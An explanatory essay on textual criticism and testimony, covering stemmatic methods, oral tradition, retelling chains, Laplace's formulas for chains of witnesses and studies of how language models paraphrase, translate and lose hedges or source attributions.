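Paolo Chiesa, in a chapter of *Handbook of Stemmatology* (edited by Philipp Roelli, 2020), counts a mistake as evidence only if several scribes are unlikely to have made it independently and a later scribe could not easily have corrected it. Leaving one name out of a list of similar names fails the first condition. An obvious slip in grammar fails the second, because a scribe could easily correct it, and the corrected copy would then seem to belong to a different family.

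One of Chiesa's examples is the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L. Where Seneca wrote *ac talibus* ("and such"), V and L both have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. Two scribes are unlikely to have made this mistake independently, so V and L share an ancestor that S does not. They also both have the common word *nimium* in place of the rarer *mimum*, but this proves little by itself, since any scribe might have misread the word that way. All three manuscripts have *fama* or *famam* ("fame") where Seneca must have written *Fabam*, part of the name of a vulgar stage show, so the archetype already had that mistake.

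### Four witnesses, one vote each?

In an invented example, a town chronicle describes a flood. The author's manuscript is lost, and four copies survive.

| Passage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The miller's death and burial | death first | burial first | burial first | burial first |
| The date of the flood | "the eve of Saint" | "the eve of Saint Luke" | "the eve of Saint Luke" | "the eve of Saint Luke" |
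| The miller's four sons | four names | three names | three names | four names |
| "The three men who saved the bridge" | two names | two names | two names | two names |
| Where the miller tied his boat | "at the staithe" | "at the gate" | "at the gate" | "at the gate" |

B, C and D also each have a slip of their own that no later scribe could have corrected by guessing.

The editor can now draw the tree. In B, C and D, the miller is buried before he drowns. Three scribes are very unlikely to have moved the same sentence to the same wrong place independently, so these copies share a lost ancestor, which the editor labels α. A is missing the saint's name, and nobody could have recovered "Luke" from it, so α does not descend from A. The errors unique to each of B, C and D show that none of them is the source of another. All four witnesses give only two names for three men. Unless the author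 miscounted, the third name was lost in an archetype, ω, from which both A and α descend.

- ω (lost archetype)
  - A
  - α (lost)
    - B
    - C
    - D

Any tired scribe could skip a name, so the editor would not add a branch linking B and C more closely based on the missing son alone.

B, C and D all took "gate" from α, so they count as one report, like the forty reprints of the Aldmouth article. A majority vote would pick "gate" by three to one, but only by counting α three times. The choice is between "gate" in α and "staithe" in A, and counting witnesses cannot settle it.

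So the editor considers which change a scribe was more likely to make. "Staithe" is a regional word for a landing stage, and a scribe who didn't know it might well have replaced it with "gate". Scribes had little reason to make the opposite change. The editor therefore judges the majority reading, "gate", to be wrong and prints "staithe".

Editors prefer the harder reading because scribes tended to replace strange words with familiar ones. This preference applies only if both readings make sense. Manuscript S of Seneca has *missurus fratrae sonante* where V and L have *missurus erat resonante*, but the reading in S is harder only because it makes no sense. A harder reading might also come from a learned scribe who replaced a plain word with a rare one to improve the style.

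Counting does work between independent branches. If a fifth copy descended independently from ω and also had "staithe", two branches out of three would support that reading. Editors ignore any witness they can show was copied from another surviving one, as a fact-checker might ignore a reprint. They don't automatically prefer the oldest witness, because a late copy of an excellent manuscript can be better than an early copy of a poor one.

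### When a scribe used more than one book

Editors who draw the tree assume that each scribe copied a single book. But many scribes compared two or more and took readings from each, which editors call contamination. The resulting copy has only some of each source's errors. If a careful scribe used each book to correct the other, the copy may have hardly any obvious errors. Chiesa warns that such a copy could look like the best witness of all, although it is the worst one for drawing the tree, because the errors that would have revealed its sources are gone.

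Maas compared contamination to a disease without a cure. The Italian classicist Giorgio Pasquali replied in *Storia della tradizione e critica del testo* (1934) that contamination was normal in many traditions. He wanted editors to study the history of each text and judge readings on their merits instead of relying on a tree. Most editors now seem closer to Pasquali in practice. They still use shared errors to identify families and discard derivative copies, but often don't try to fit every witness into one tree.

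Moors and McCollum show in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree* how badly contamination can affect the classical method. They studied the *Martijn Trilogy*, a Middle Dutch poem with 18 witnesses. In 1918, two editors drew a stemma from the ten witnesses then known and complained of a labyrinth of crossing paths. A program that follows the common-error method produced a tree for those ten only when the researchers lowered its conflict threshold to 0.01. With all 18 witnesses, it still ran into irreconcilable conflicts at 0.0001. Increasing the number of passages from 116 to 435 only added conflicts.

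Moors and McCollum then used a Bayesian program from biology, which searches millions of possible trees for those that best explain the variants, the dates of the witnesses and the likely rates of copying and loss. The results largely agreed with the 1918 stemma. This agreement is encouraging, but nobody knows whether the 1918 stemma is right, and the smaller set of passages came from its editors. The program also cannot represent contamination. Its estimates imply that a typical scribe changed between 25% and 70% of the variable passages in a single copying, which Moors and McCollum find suspiciously high.

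### Bédier's forest of two-branched trees

Joseph Bédier, a French medievalist, raised a different doubt in 1928. Of 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts, 105 divided into exactly two branches at the top. An editor with three independent branches has to accept a reading that two of them share, but an editor with only two can choose whenever they disagree. Bédier suspected that editors kept merging branches until they had that freedom. He preferred to print one good manuscript with few corrections.

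*Testing stemmata against the evidence* (Jurczak, 2026) reports the same pattern in a large German series of editions, where 90 of 94 trees have two branches at the top. But three editors drew 70 of those trees, so the count is weaker evidence about editors in general than it seems.

One reply to Bédier is that heavy losses would produce this pattern. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, tested the idea on medieval French stories about heroes such as Charlemagne and Arthur by simulating how manuscripts are copied and lost. Each simulated text starts as one manuscript. At every step, each existing manuscript has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of being lost. After 250 years the copying stops, but the losses continue for another 250. The settings that best matched the real manuscripts implied that 1.4% to 4.4% of manuscripts and 42%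 to 66% of works survived. The archetype was typically about two rounds of copying away from the original, so even a perfect stemma would often not lead back to the author's text.

Loss produces many two-branched trees, though probably not enough to match the share that editors draw. Jurczak compares one version of the simulation, in which 65% of trees had two branches, with 117 trees that editors drew for Old French romances, of which 77% did. The study's preprint, *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025), claims to settle the controversy. That claim is too strong, but the simulations show that a majority of two-branched trees is not in itself a sign of bias.

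Coincidence may explain part of the remaining gap. Suppose scribes made exactly three copies of an archetype. In a long enough text, two of the copies will share an easy mistake by chance. An editor or program that treats every shared mistake as inherited will group those two copies as a family, which reduces three branches to two. Jurczak therefore proposes requiring more support for a family than chance agreements would provide.

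Jurczak also examined fourteen texts from the German series to see whether the variants that editors had printed supported the editors' own top divisions. The variants supported the divisions in four texts, contradicted them in four and left six undecided. The smaller families lower in the stemma were much more secure.

An editor also has to decide which readings are errors before knowing what the original said. For example, two passages in a ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious appear in only three manuscripts. If the author wrote them, the other manuscripts share an omission and form a family, but if a later scribe added them, the three manuscripts share an addition and are the family instead. The modern editor judged the passages authentic and explained why, and Jurczak found nothing else in the variants that would decide the question.

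The poem that prompted Bédier's doubts, the *Lai de l'Ombre*, has the same difficulty. Its shared readings show which of the seven manuscripts belong together. But Bédier's two-branch tree and the three-branch tree proposed by his rival Henri Quentin both fit these groups, with the archetype attached at different points.

### Tests where the true tree is known

Researchers can't check a reconstruction of a real tradition against its true history, so some have created artificial traditions. For *Copystree* (Pompei, Loreto and Tria, 2018), students in Rome played a game in which they copied short passages against the clock. The game gradually covered or deleted letters to imitate ageing, and recorded who had copied what. In at least one tradition, the same new word appeared in two separate lines of copying, a coincidence that can mislead an editor. Players also corrected earlier mistakes, which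 removed evidence of how the copies were related.

Pompei and colleagues tried three tree-building programs on the results. One measure checks how a program grouped each set of four copies. On average, the programs got 10% to 19% of these groupings wrong, compared with about half for random trees. They did much worse on a stricter measure of whether individual branches were correct.

In an older test, volunteers copied a Finnish text by hand, producing 37 witnesses. Jurczak scored several methods on how closely their trees matched the true one, and the best scored around 80 out of 100. A method designed to pick out likely indicative errors scored 69, only one point more than a method that groups witnesses by overall similarity, so following the traditional principle more closely doesn't guarantee a better tree.

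Jurczak then gave fifteen language models the same table of readings, with neutral labels for the witnesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82.5 over six runs, level with the best specialised methods. The other models that returned a tree scored at least seven points below Jurczak's own method.

The reasons the models gave were much weaker than the best tree. Eight models cited 306 pieces of evidence that a program could check. Only 41% were readings shared by all the witnesses named and by no others, which is what a family requires. For Claude Fable 5.2, only 5 of 34 met this requirement. An editor could not defend a tree with such evidence, even if the tree was correct. The models may also have recognised the text, because the Finnish data and their true tree have been public since 2007 and Jurczak did not test the models on a new tradition.

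### Shared false values on the web

The same reasoning can detect copying between websites. Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, start from the fact that a question such as where a researcher works has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two accurate sites will often agree on the right answer independently, but they will rarely give the same wrong answer unless one copied the other or both used the same source.

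A simplified version of their model shows how large the difference is. Let ε be the share of values each site gets wrong when working independently, *n* the number of equally likely wrong answers to each question, and *c* the share of its values that a copying site takes from the other. The table uses the illustrative values ε = 0.2, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8.

| The two sites share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
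|---|---|---|---|
| a true value | (1 − ε)² = 0.64 | *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| a false value | ε²/*n* = 0.004 | *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n* ≈ 0.161 | about 40 |

If the questions are separate, the ratios multiply. Three shared true values multiply the odds of copying versus independence by only 1.7, while three shared false values multiply them by about 65,000. This test needs no shared wording, so it works on bare facts, unlike the near-duplicate detector that Metales and colleagues ran on news articles.

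Like an editor, the program has to decide which values are false. Dong and colleagues estimate the true values, use them to estimate which sites copied, give copied values less weight, and then repeat the process. A widespread misconception can still cause trouble because many sites may repeat it without copying from one another, just as scribes can make the same easy slip independently.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, apply the principle to language models to test whether a suspect model derives from a particular source model, for example through further training. They put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the source model and discard those it answers correctly, those where its wrong answer is unstable, and those where an unrelated model often gives the same wrong answer. They choose 40 of the remaining questions and count how often the suspect model repeats the source's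 wrong answers.

At a threshold where 1% of unrelated pairs raised a false alarm, the test identified 88% of related pairs when it used unusual, stable errors. It identified 44% with 40 questions chosen at random from those the source got wrong, and 14% with 40 chosen at random from all questions. The test assumes that nobody has changed the suspect model to evade it.

### Language models as scribes

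Language models can also stand in for the copyists. In *Simulating Complex Immediate Textual Variation with Large Language Models*, Aguilar-Canto, Espinosa-Juárez and Calvo (2025) generated 100 short news items and had six models rewrite them. They converted every version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how close the median of the rewrites was to the original, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

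When the models only paraphrased, the median scored 0.961, slightly above the best single model at 0.954. When they had to give the story a positive or negative slant, the median scored 0.980 and the most restrained model 0.981, but the difference was not statistically significant. Aguilar-Canto and colleagues see some support here for Bédier's preference for one good copy.

The set-up favoured averaging because every model worked directly from the original. If half of them had worked from one faulty rewrite, the median would have moved towards that rewrite's faults, as the vote for "gate" did. Closeness in meaning is also a loose standard, because two versions of the Aldmouth story could score almost the same even if one had "two hours" and the other "three hours".

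### A model as a contaminated copy

A language model resembles a heavily contaminated copy. It learns from an enormous number of texts, many of which disagree, and can combine what it learned from several of them in one answer. Where one source has a mistake and most others don't, the model may well give the correct version, which removes the clue that would have linked it to that source. It may also favour familiar wording over rare wording, as the scribe of α did with "staithe". As a result, an answer can be free of errors but impossible to trace to its sources.

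Distinctive errors are therefore the most useful clues to where a model got a claim. A correct date could have come from any of thousands of pages, but the advice to put glue on pizza pointed to a joke on Reddit because hardly anyone else had said it. If a model says the Aldmouth bridge stayed open for three hours when the electronic log shows two, the mistake suggests the claim goes back to the keeper, but it doesn't show which of the forty reprints the model learned it from.

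Models differ from contaminated manuscripts in other ways. A manuscript has one fixed reading in each place, while a model can give different answers to the same question. Scribes mostly chose between readings in front of them, but a model can produce a statement that was in none of its sources, so an error may have no ancestor. Two models can share an invented error because they learned similar tendencies, even if neither learned the error from a particular document. A shared error is therefore weaker evidence of a common source for two models than for two manuscripts.

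People who study models also have an advantage over people who study manuscripts. The books a medieval scribe worked from have usually been lost, but a model's developer may still have the training data, and can search it or estimate which documents affected an answer.

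## Judging reports passed on by word of mouth

Unlike a manuscript, a spoken account leaves nothing to compare until somebody records it, so historians who use such accounts study how they are told as well as their content.

Oral history consists of recorded interviews with people who lived through the events, while oral tradition consists of accounts that people have handed down by word of mouth for more than a generation. If a historian interviews the Aldmouth bridge keeper about the storm, the recording is oral history. If the keeper's great-grandchildren tell a story about the storm that they learned at home, the story is oral tradition. The keeper can report the storm first-hand, but the family's story is relayed, and the family may no longer know everyone who relayed it.

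### Who told it, to whom, and why

Jan Vansina, a Belgian historian, worked out much of the method for judging oral tradition. While living among the Bushong in the Congo in the 1950s, he realised that he could treat their poems as texts and assess them by the same rules as any other historical source. His book *Oral Tradition as History* (1985) sets out the questions to ask.

A recording captures only one performance. A court singer at a coronation and a grandmother at home may describe the same king differently, and either may leave things out when talking to a foreign visitor with a tape recorder. Historians therefore note who was speaking, to whom and on what occasion, and try to record other people's versions.

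They also ask who could correct the performer. At the royal court of Rwanda, specialists memorised parts of a secret code of ritual. Supervision like this can keep an account stable for a long time, but the supervisors also decide which account people keep.

Verse and melody protect wording because listeners notice a changed word more easily. Vansina cites a Hawaiian hymn of 618 lines that collectors recorded in identical form on two islands. Storytellers more often keep the plot but choose their own words, as some hadith transmitters did when they passed on the meaning of a report. Even a perfectly preserved hymn shows only what an earlier singer sang, and the singer may have been flattering someone.

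Many accounts of the past justify who holds land or rank, and they can change when the holders do. Around 1900, British officials in what is now northern Ghana recorded that the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, who ruled its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and people said the founder had five sons. Jack Goody and Ian Watt, who discussed the case in 1963, thought societies without writing tend to adjust the past to fit the present. Vansina agreed that this happens but thought Goody and Watt overstated it, because traditions also preserve details that no longer suit anybody.

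Written accounts can also feed back into spoken ones. In 1884 the American folklorist Charles Leland published a story in which Kluskap, a hero of the Mi'kmaq and neighbouring peoples, kills his evil brother, a wolf. Children's books and Canadian television later retold it, and nearly everyone in the Maritime provinces now seems to know it. A collector who hears the story there today can't assume that it was passed down by word of mouth. The historian David Henige described similar feedback on the coast of Ghana.

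### Missing centuries and borrowed ancestors

Vansina noticed that communities often know a lot about recent times and about their origins, but very little about the period between. He called this period the floating gap because it moves forward in time as generations pass. In the 1880s, the Tio of the Congo gave detailed accounts going back to about 1800, but in 1960 their detailed accounts went back only to about 1880.

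As people forget the middle period, the founder seems to have lived more recently. Suppose ten generations separate a chief from the founder of the family, but the family remembers only six. A historian who allows thirty years per generation would place the founder 180 years ago instead of 300. Lists of rulers can also be too long. If three brothers ruled one after another and later tellers describe them as father, son and grandson, the list counts one generation as three.

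Some historians thought problems like these ruled out oral tradition. W. G. Clarence-Smith argued that traditions are selective, lack absolute dates and belong very much to the present. Vansina objected to this wholesale condemnation in *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)*. His book treats reliability as something to judge separately for each tradition. This seems right, since the same objections apply to many written chronicles.

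Traditions that agree may not be independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. If two neighbouring kingdoms both say that their founder came from across the lake, both founders may have come from there. But neighbours trade, marry and visit one another's courts, so one kingdom may have borrowed a prestigious ancestor from the other. Vansina warned that historians can't treat even two speakers from one community as independent, because people hear each other's versions all the time. Stemmatics calls this kind of mixing contamination, and it is normal in oral tradition. Agreement is stronger evidence if the groups had little contact, or if archaeology supports the story.

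### When a mistake is evidence

Alessandro Portelli, an Italian oral historian, made the best-known case for valuing spoken accounts even when they are wrong. In his essay "What Makes Oral History Different" (1979), he argued that interviews show what people wanted to do, how they understood their actions at the time and how they see them now. In a passage that Quality Research International quotes, he wrote that oral sources have "a different credibility" and that "wrong" statements can still be psychologically true.

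Portelli's main example is Luigi Trastulli, a steelworker from Terni who died in 1949 when police fired on workers protesting against NATO. According to History Matters, a teaching website, people who told the story routinely got the date, place and reason wrong. Many moved the death to 1953, when workers fought the police in the streets over mass layoffs at the steelworks. Portelli argued that a death in a fight for jobs made more sense to them than one at a protest about a treaty. The mistake was therefore evidence of what the death meant in Terni.

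But Portelli could recognise the mistake only because other records established the date. He writes in his essay that historians must first check an oral source's facts, as they would with any source. He later added, in a line reproduced by the University of Texas iSchool, that "falsehood, manipulation, and error" still exist.

His explanation is also harder to check than the date. If twenty workers give the same wrong year, they may share a feeling about the death, or they may have heard the story from the same few colleagues. An editor of manuscripts would suspect the second. Both could be true, since people tend to repeat the version that makes sense to them. Either way, we can learn about the tellers from the mistake, but very little about the shooting.

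### Bartlett's chains of readers

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett began experiments on retelling at Cambridge in 1913 and described them in *Remembering* (1932). In his method of serial reproduction, one person read a text twice and wrote it down from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next person did the same with that version, and so on.

His most famous text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which two young men meet a war party in canoes. In one chain, it changed as follows:

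| | Original | Tenth version |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A river near Egulac | The "Bay of Manpapan", which the original never mentions |
| Why one man refuses to go | His relatives do not know where he is | His old mother depends on him |
| The war party | Ghosts | Ordinary men |
| The other man's death | He feels no pain, then dies at sunrise as something black comes out of his mouth | He dies of his wound |

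People dropped details that made no sense to them, such as the black thing. They gave better reasons for others, such as the dependent mother. They also made strange things familiar, as when one reader turned the ghosts into a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the story had become conventional, it changed much less.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's experiments do not justify the common textbook conclusion that memory is always unreliable, although Bartlett sometimes wrote as if they did. He chose folk stories partly because he expected them to change a lot, and he admitted that the set-up encouraged people to shorten them. His participants wrote alone, with no listeners to interrupt or correct them. About ten years later, one woman could still recall two names from the story.

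Wagoner adds in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that Bartlett was interested in how each person reconstructed the material, and that later psychologists criticised his methods as too loose. Bartlett's experiments are good evidence of the kinds of change to expect, but not of how often those changes occur in ordinary conversation.

### Language models in the chain

Researchers have since tested language models in retelling chains like Bartlett's. In the most direct comparison, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* (Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues, 2024), people and an early version of ChatGPT retold 116 short stories over three steps. ChatGPT shortened each story sharply in the first retelling and changed little after that. People shortened the stories more gradually, and 55–60% of the concepts in each human retelling were new. Both kept the stories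 about as happy or sad as they had been.

In one story, a lonely man wants to talk politics with his neighbours, who make the excuse that they have work to do. ChatGPT's versions say the neighbours decline "due to work", which loses the implication that they are making an excuse. By the third human retelling, the man and his wife are fighting over politics, which nobody does in the original.

The comparison was not quite equal, because people had to write from memory after the story had left the screen, while ChatGPT had the previous version in its input. This may explain some of ChatGPT's stability.

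Longer chains show more drift. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models, which rephrased a text, continued it or took inspiration from it. They measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line to predict each property at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

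If *s* is 0, every text ends up with the same value. If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeated chains move texts towards *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call an attractor. They define its strength as 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 200 characters and *s* is 0.5, the attractor is 400 characters, and a text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 700 after one chain and 550 after a second.

Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell towards zero. Attractors were weakest when models only had to rephrase the text. The result of one step was also a poor predictor of the result of a whole chain. In one comparison, Mistral's first output was less toxic than Llama's, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic. None of these measures shows whether the facts were preserved.

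In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times, and measured the share of statements in each version that the original supported. That share fell least with French and most with Thai. When each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, with two models sharing the work, the share fell to about 5% after ten rounds, or fifty translations.

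In one of the Thai chains, a court fines a lorry driver whose load of slabs wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus has received a $50,000 fine. By the hundredth, a small car has received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number stayed the same but changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation, so a check that looked only for the figure 50,000 would have missed the change.

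These chains are a severe test, since people rarely translate a news story into Thai a hundred times, and the models tested are now well out of date. Stricter instructions reduced the drift, as did a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random. At almost zero temperature, French chains lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady.

### Lost doubts and lost sources

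A retelling can keep every fact and still make a claim sound more certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the rewritten sentence gave it as the cause.

Another model judged whether each original or its paraphrase sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. Its answers were closer to the consensus of human raters than the average rater's were, although the raters often disagreed. Certainty shifted in 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased scientific findings. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

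Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Nearly all of the change in scientific findings came at the first step, while the change in radiology reports kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the original after one step and 40% after five. For four of the five models, the share of sentences that became less certain stayed below 15%, so the errors did not cancel out.

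Larger models were only sometimes better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings when rewriting them as news, compared with 74.8% for Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smallest model in its family. Telling models to preserve certainty removed most of the bias towards overconfidence, but about 40% of the sentences still became more or less certain. Removing randomness made the problem worse, although it had helped preserve facts in the translation chains.

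Spoken testimony may be especially likely to lose its expressions of doubt when summarised, because speakers often express doubt informally, with phrases such as "I think" or "if I remember right". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube transcripts. Summarising tended to remove conversational hedges, and a smaller rise in formal hedges did not make up for the loss.

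The name of the source can disappear too. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives an example about a drug recall. One document reports that the company blamed an impurity on an outside supplier, while another reports that government investigators traced it to the company's own plant. A model's summary linked the impurity to the supplier without mentioning that this was the company's claim or that the investigators disagreed. This single example doesn't show how often such omissions happen. In a more systematic study, *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) found that models summarising or compressing notes often kept a claim but weakened or dropped the label marking it as unverified.

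People lose qualifications as well. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings, and 23.9% differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% for the models. This is only a rough comparison, because the journalists had more context and different aims. In the experiments so far, people working from memory tended to lose unfamiliar details and invent new ones, while models given the text more often lost implications and doubts. Readers are less likely to notice a missing qualification than an invented detail.

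### What an interviewer can ask

With a living witness, a historian can try to recover what the retelling lost. oral-history.ir's *What Is Oral History?* describes the interview as a dialogue in which each answer shapes the next question. An interviewer could ask the Aldmouth bridge keeper:

- Did you read the clock yourself, or did a colleague tell you the time?
- Where were you standing when the bridge jammed?
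- Had you seen the newspaper article before you first told anyone it was three hours?
- Would anyone have blamed you if it had been longer?

The keeper may lie or misremember, but the questions are about the keeper's own experiences. The interviewer can compare the answers with the layout of the cabin, the staff rota and the date of the article.

A model can answer the same questions fluently, but it has no firsthand knowledge of what happened in the cabin. If it learned the figure in training, it normally has no memory of doing so, and "I read it in the town paper" may be only a plausible guess. If the figure came from a document in its input, the researcher can open the document instead of questioning the model.

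Researchers can ask a language model the same question a hundred times in separate conversations, changing one word or one document each time, without its earlier answers affecting later ones. An interviewer cannot do this with a witness, because a witness who has told a story once may afterwards remember both the event and telling the story.

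## Calculating the strength of a chain and of several chains

Retelling experiments show how a story changes, but a reader who has only the last version also needs to know how much to trust it. Philosophers and mathematicians have argued about this since the seventeenth century, at first because some thought the evidence for ancient events was getting weaker over time.

### Does testimony wear out?

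John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), applied a rule of English law to testimony in general. Courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of a copy. Similarly, he thought, a credible witness's own knowledge is good proof, another person's report of it is weaker, and hearsay of hearsay is weaker still. He complained that many people instead trusted opinions more the older those opinions were. Locke wrote that "no probability can rise higher than its first original", so a claim that depends on one witness gets no stronger when hundreds of later writers cite it.

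In 1699, the Scottish mathematician John Craig tried to calculate how evidence for a historical event loses strength. According to MacTutor's *Craig, John*, he argued that it weakens with time, distance and the number of people who pass it on, and gets stronger with more witnesses and more independent communications. MacTutor's companion biography, *John Craig*, adds that he expected the evidence for the gospels to reach zero in 3144 and took that year as the latest possible date for the Second Coming. An anonymous essay from 1699, now credited to Bishop George Hooper, gives separate calculations for a story passed from one reporter to the next and a story that several reporters each vouch for.

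David Hume considered the problem in *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thought it absurd that people would ever doubt the existence of Julius Caesar as long as printing continued. Yet news of an ancient event passed through many people before a historian wrote it down, and then through countless copies. If every step weakens the evidence, none should be left in the end. Hume answered that the steps are all alike, since each depends on the honesty of printers and copyists, and somebody who understands one step understands them all.

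This explains why people still believe in Caesar better than it justifies the belief. If each step loses a little reliability, a thousand identical steps still lose more than one. A stronger defence is that printers almost never make a mistake that would turn a real general into an imaginary one, and that readers can compare copies from many separate lines of copying.

Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher of testimony, has questioned the idea that speakers must know something themselves to pass on knowledge of it. In her best-known example, a teacher who believes in creationism accurately teaches evolution from reliable materials, and the pupils learn something the teacher doesn't believe. So the strength of a link depends on what the transmitter says, not what they think. Accurate transmission doesn't make up for a weak origin, since the pupils still depend on whoever wrote the materials. But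 Locke's rule does fail when a transmitter adds evidence. If the Aldmouth reporter had checked the keeper's figure against the electronic log, the newspaper would have been a better source than the keeper.

### One chain

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *De la probabilité des témoignages* (1820), worked out how much a chain loses. The simplest case is a yes-or-no claim, such as "the bridge was still open at midnight". Suppose the origin is right, and each of *n* transmitters passes on what they heard with probability *p* and otherwise reverses it. Let *c*ₖ be the probability that the report is correct after *k* transmitters. It can be correct after the next one because it was correct and the transmitter kept it, or because it was wrong and the transmitter reversed it again:

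*c*ₖ₊₁ = *p c*ₖ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*ₖ)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*c*ₖ₊₁ − ½ = (2*p* − 1)(*c*ₖ − ½)

Each transmitter therefore multiplies the report's advantage over a coin toss by 2*p* − 1. Since *c*₀ = 1, the result after *n* transmitters is

*c*ₙ = (1 + (2*p* − 1)ⁿ) / 2

The table compares this with two simpler rules. The weakest-link rule gives the whole chain the reliability of its worst transmitter. The product rule multiplies the reliabilities together, which gives the chance that no step failed.

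| Transmitters, each 90% reliable | Weakest link | No step failed | Final report correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.51 |

With five transmitters, the gap between 0.59 and 0.66 is the chance that two or four mistakes cancelled out. This happens much less often when there are many possible answers, because a second mistake will rarely restore the original. For *m* equally likely answers, Laplace's formula becomes

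*c*ₙ = 1/*m* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × ((*mp* − 1)/(*m* − 1))ⁿ

With ten possible answers, the probability that the report is correct after five transmitters is 0.60, and as the number of possible answers *m* grows, the result approaches the product rule. Multiplying is therefore nearly right for a figure such as "three hours". For a yes-or-no claim, a report is almost useless as evidence either way after twenty steps, but multiplying gives 0.12, which misleadingly looks like strong evidence that the claim is false.

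Craig's zero may have meant something similar. The historian Stephen Stigler, whom MacTutor quotes, reads Craig's "probability" as the logarithm of the probability of the surviving testimony if the event happened divided by its probability if the event didn't. On that reading, zero means the testimony no longer favours either side.

The product rule and the chain formula both assume that transmitters fail independently. If all five transmitters fail on the same 10% of claims, such as those in illegible handwriting, the chance that no step failed is 0.9, which is also the weakest-link rule's result. If each fails on a different 10%, the chance is only 0.5. The weakest-link rule therefore assumes the most favourable case, and it gives one careful transmitter the same score as a chain of twenty equally careful ones. But it needs only a ranking, so it suits grades like "reliable" and "sincere"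 that have no numbers attached. Some software for AI systems uses it.

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, uses the product rule in *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services handle human informants. If a source who is 0.9 reliable repeats something from a source who is 0.5 reliable, Tucker gives the result a reliability of 0.45. This works because Tucker defines reliability as the share of the original information that survives. But 0.45 can't be the probability that a yes-or-no claim is true. If the first source is right half the time, the claim still has a 0.5 probability of being true after the second source repeats it, even with occasional errors.

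The chain formula also assumes that transmitters turn yes into no as often as no into yes, but real ones may not. Belem and colleagues found that most models increased the certainty of claims much more often than they reduced it, so a long chain of such models would drift towards certainty regardless of the original claim.

### Several reports of one claim

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine reports. It starts with the odds that a claim is true before anyone reports it, and multiplies them by how many times more probable each report is if the claim is true than if it is false. A report from a source that is right 65% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Three independent reports of this kind multiply them by 1.86³, or about 6.4, which turns even odds into a probability of 0.865.

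Three exact copies leave the probability at 0.65. Once a reader has seen the original, a copy would look the same whether the claim was true or false, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

When three independent sources, each wrong 35% of the time, agree on a yes-or-no claim, the claim has a 13.5% chance of being false. Out of 10,000 yes-or-no claims, all three sources will be right about 2,746 times and all three wrong about 429 times, and they will disagree on the other 6,825. They therefore agree on 3,175 claims, and 429 is 13.5% of those. The chance that all three are wrong, 0.35³ or 4.3%, is lower because it is a share of all 10,000 claims, including those on which the sources disagree.

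C. A. J. Coady, who wrote an influential book on testimony, asked how another witness could help a jury whose confidence already exceeds that witness's reliability. A fourth independent report, also 65% reliable, helps because it multiplies the odds by 1.86, as each of the others did, and raises the probability from 0.865 to 0.92. Laplace showed that when equally reliable witnesses disagree, opposing reports cancel, so five for and two against count as three for.

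The starting odds matter too. If a claim had only a 1% chance of being true, the same three reports would raise it to 6%. If it was already 90% likely, a single 65% report would raise it to 94%. Tucker states that information from one source can never be more probable than the source is reliable. The second example shows that this is wrong as a general rule, though it is right when the starting odds are even.

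Some improbable events need more reliable witnesses than others. Laplace illustrated this with draws from an urn. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 numbered tickets, and a witness who is right 90% of the time reports that number 537 was drawn. The probability that the report is true is 90%, even though each ticket had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being drawn. If the urn instead holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the same witness reports the white ball, the probability that the report is true is less than 1%. The second report is less credible because a witness who misreports a black ball can only say "white", whereas one who misreports a ticket could name any of 999 wrong numbers and would seldom say 537.

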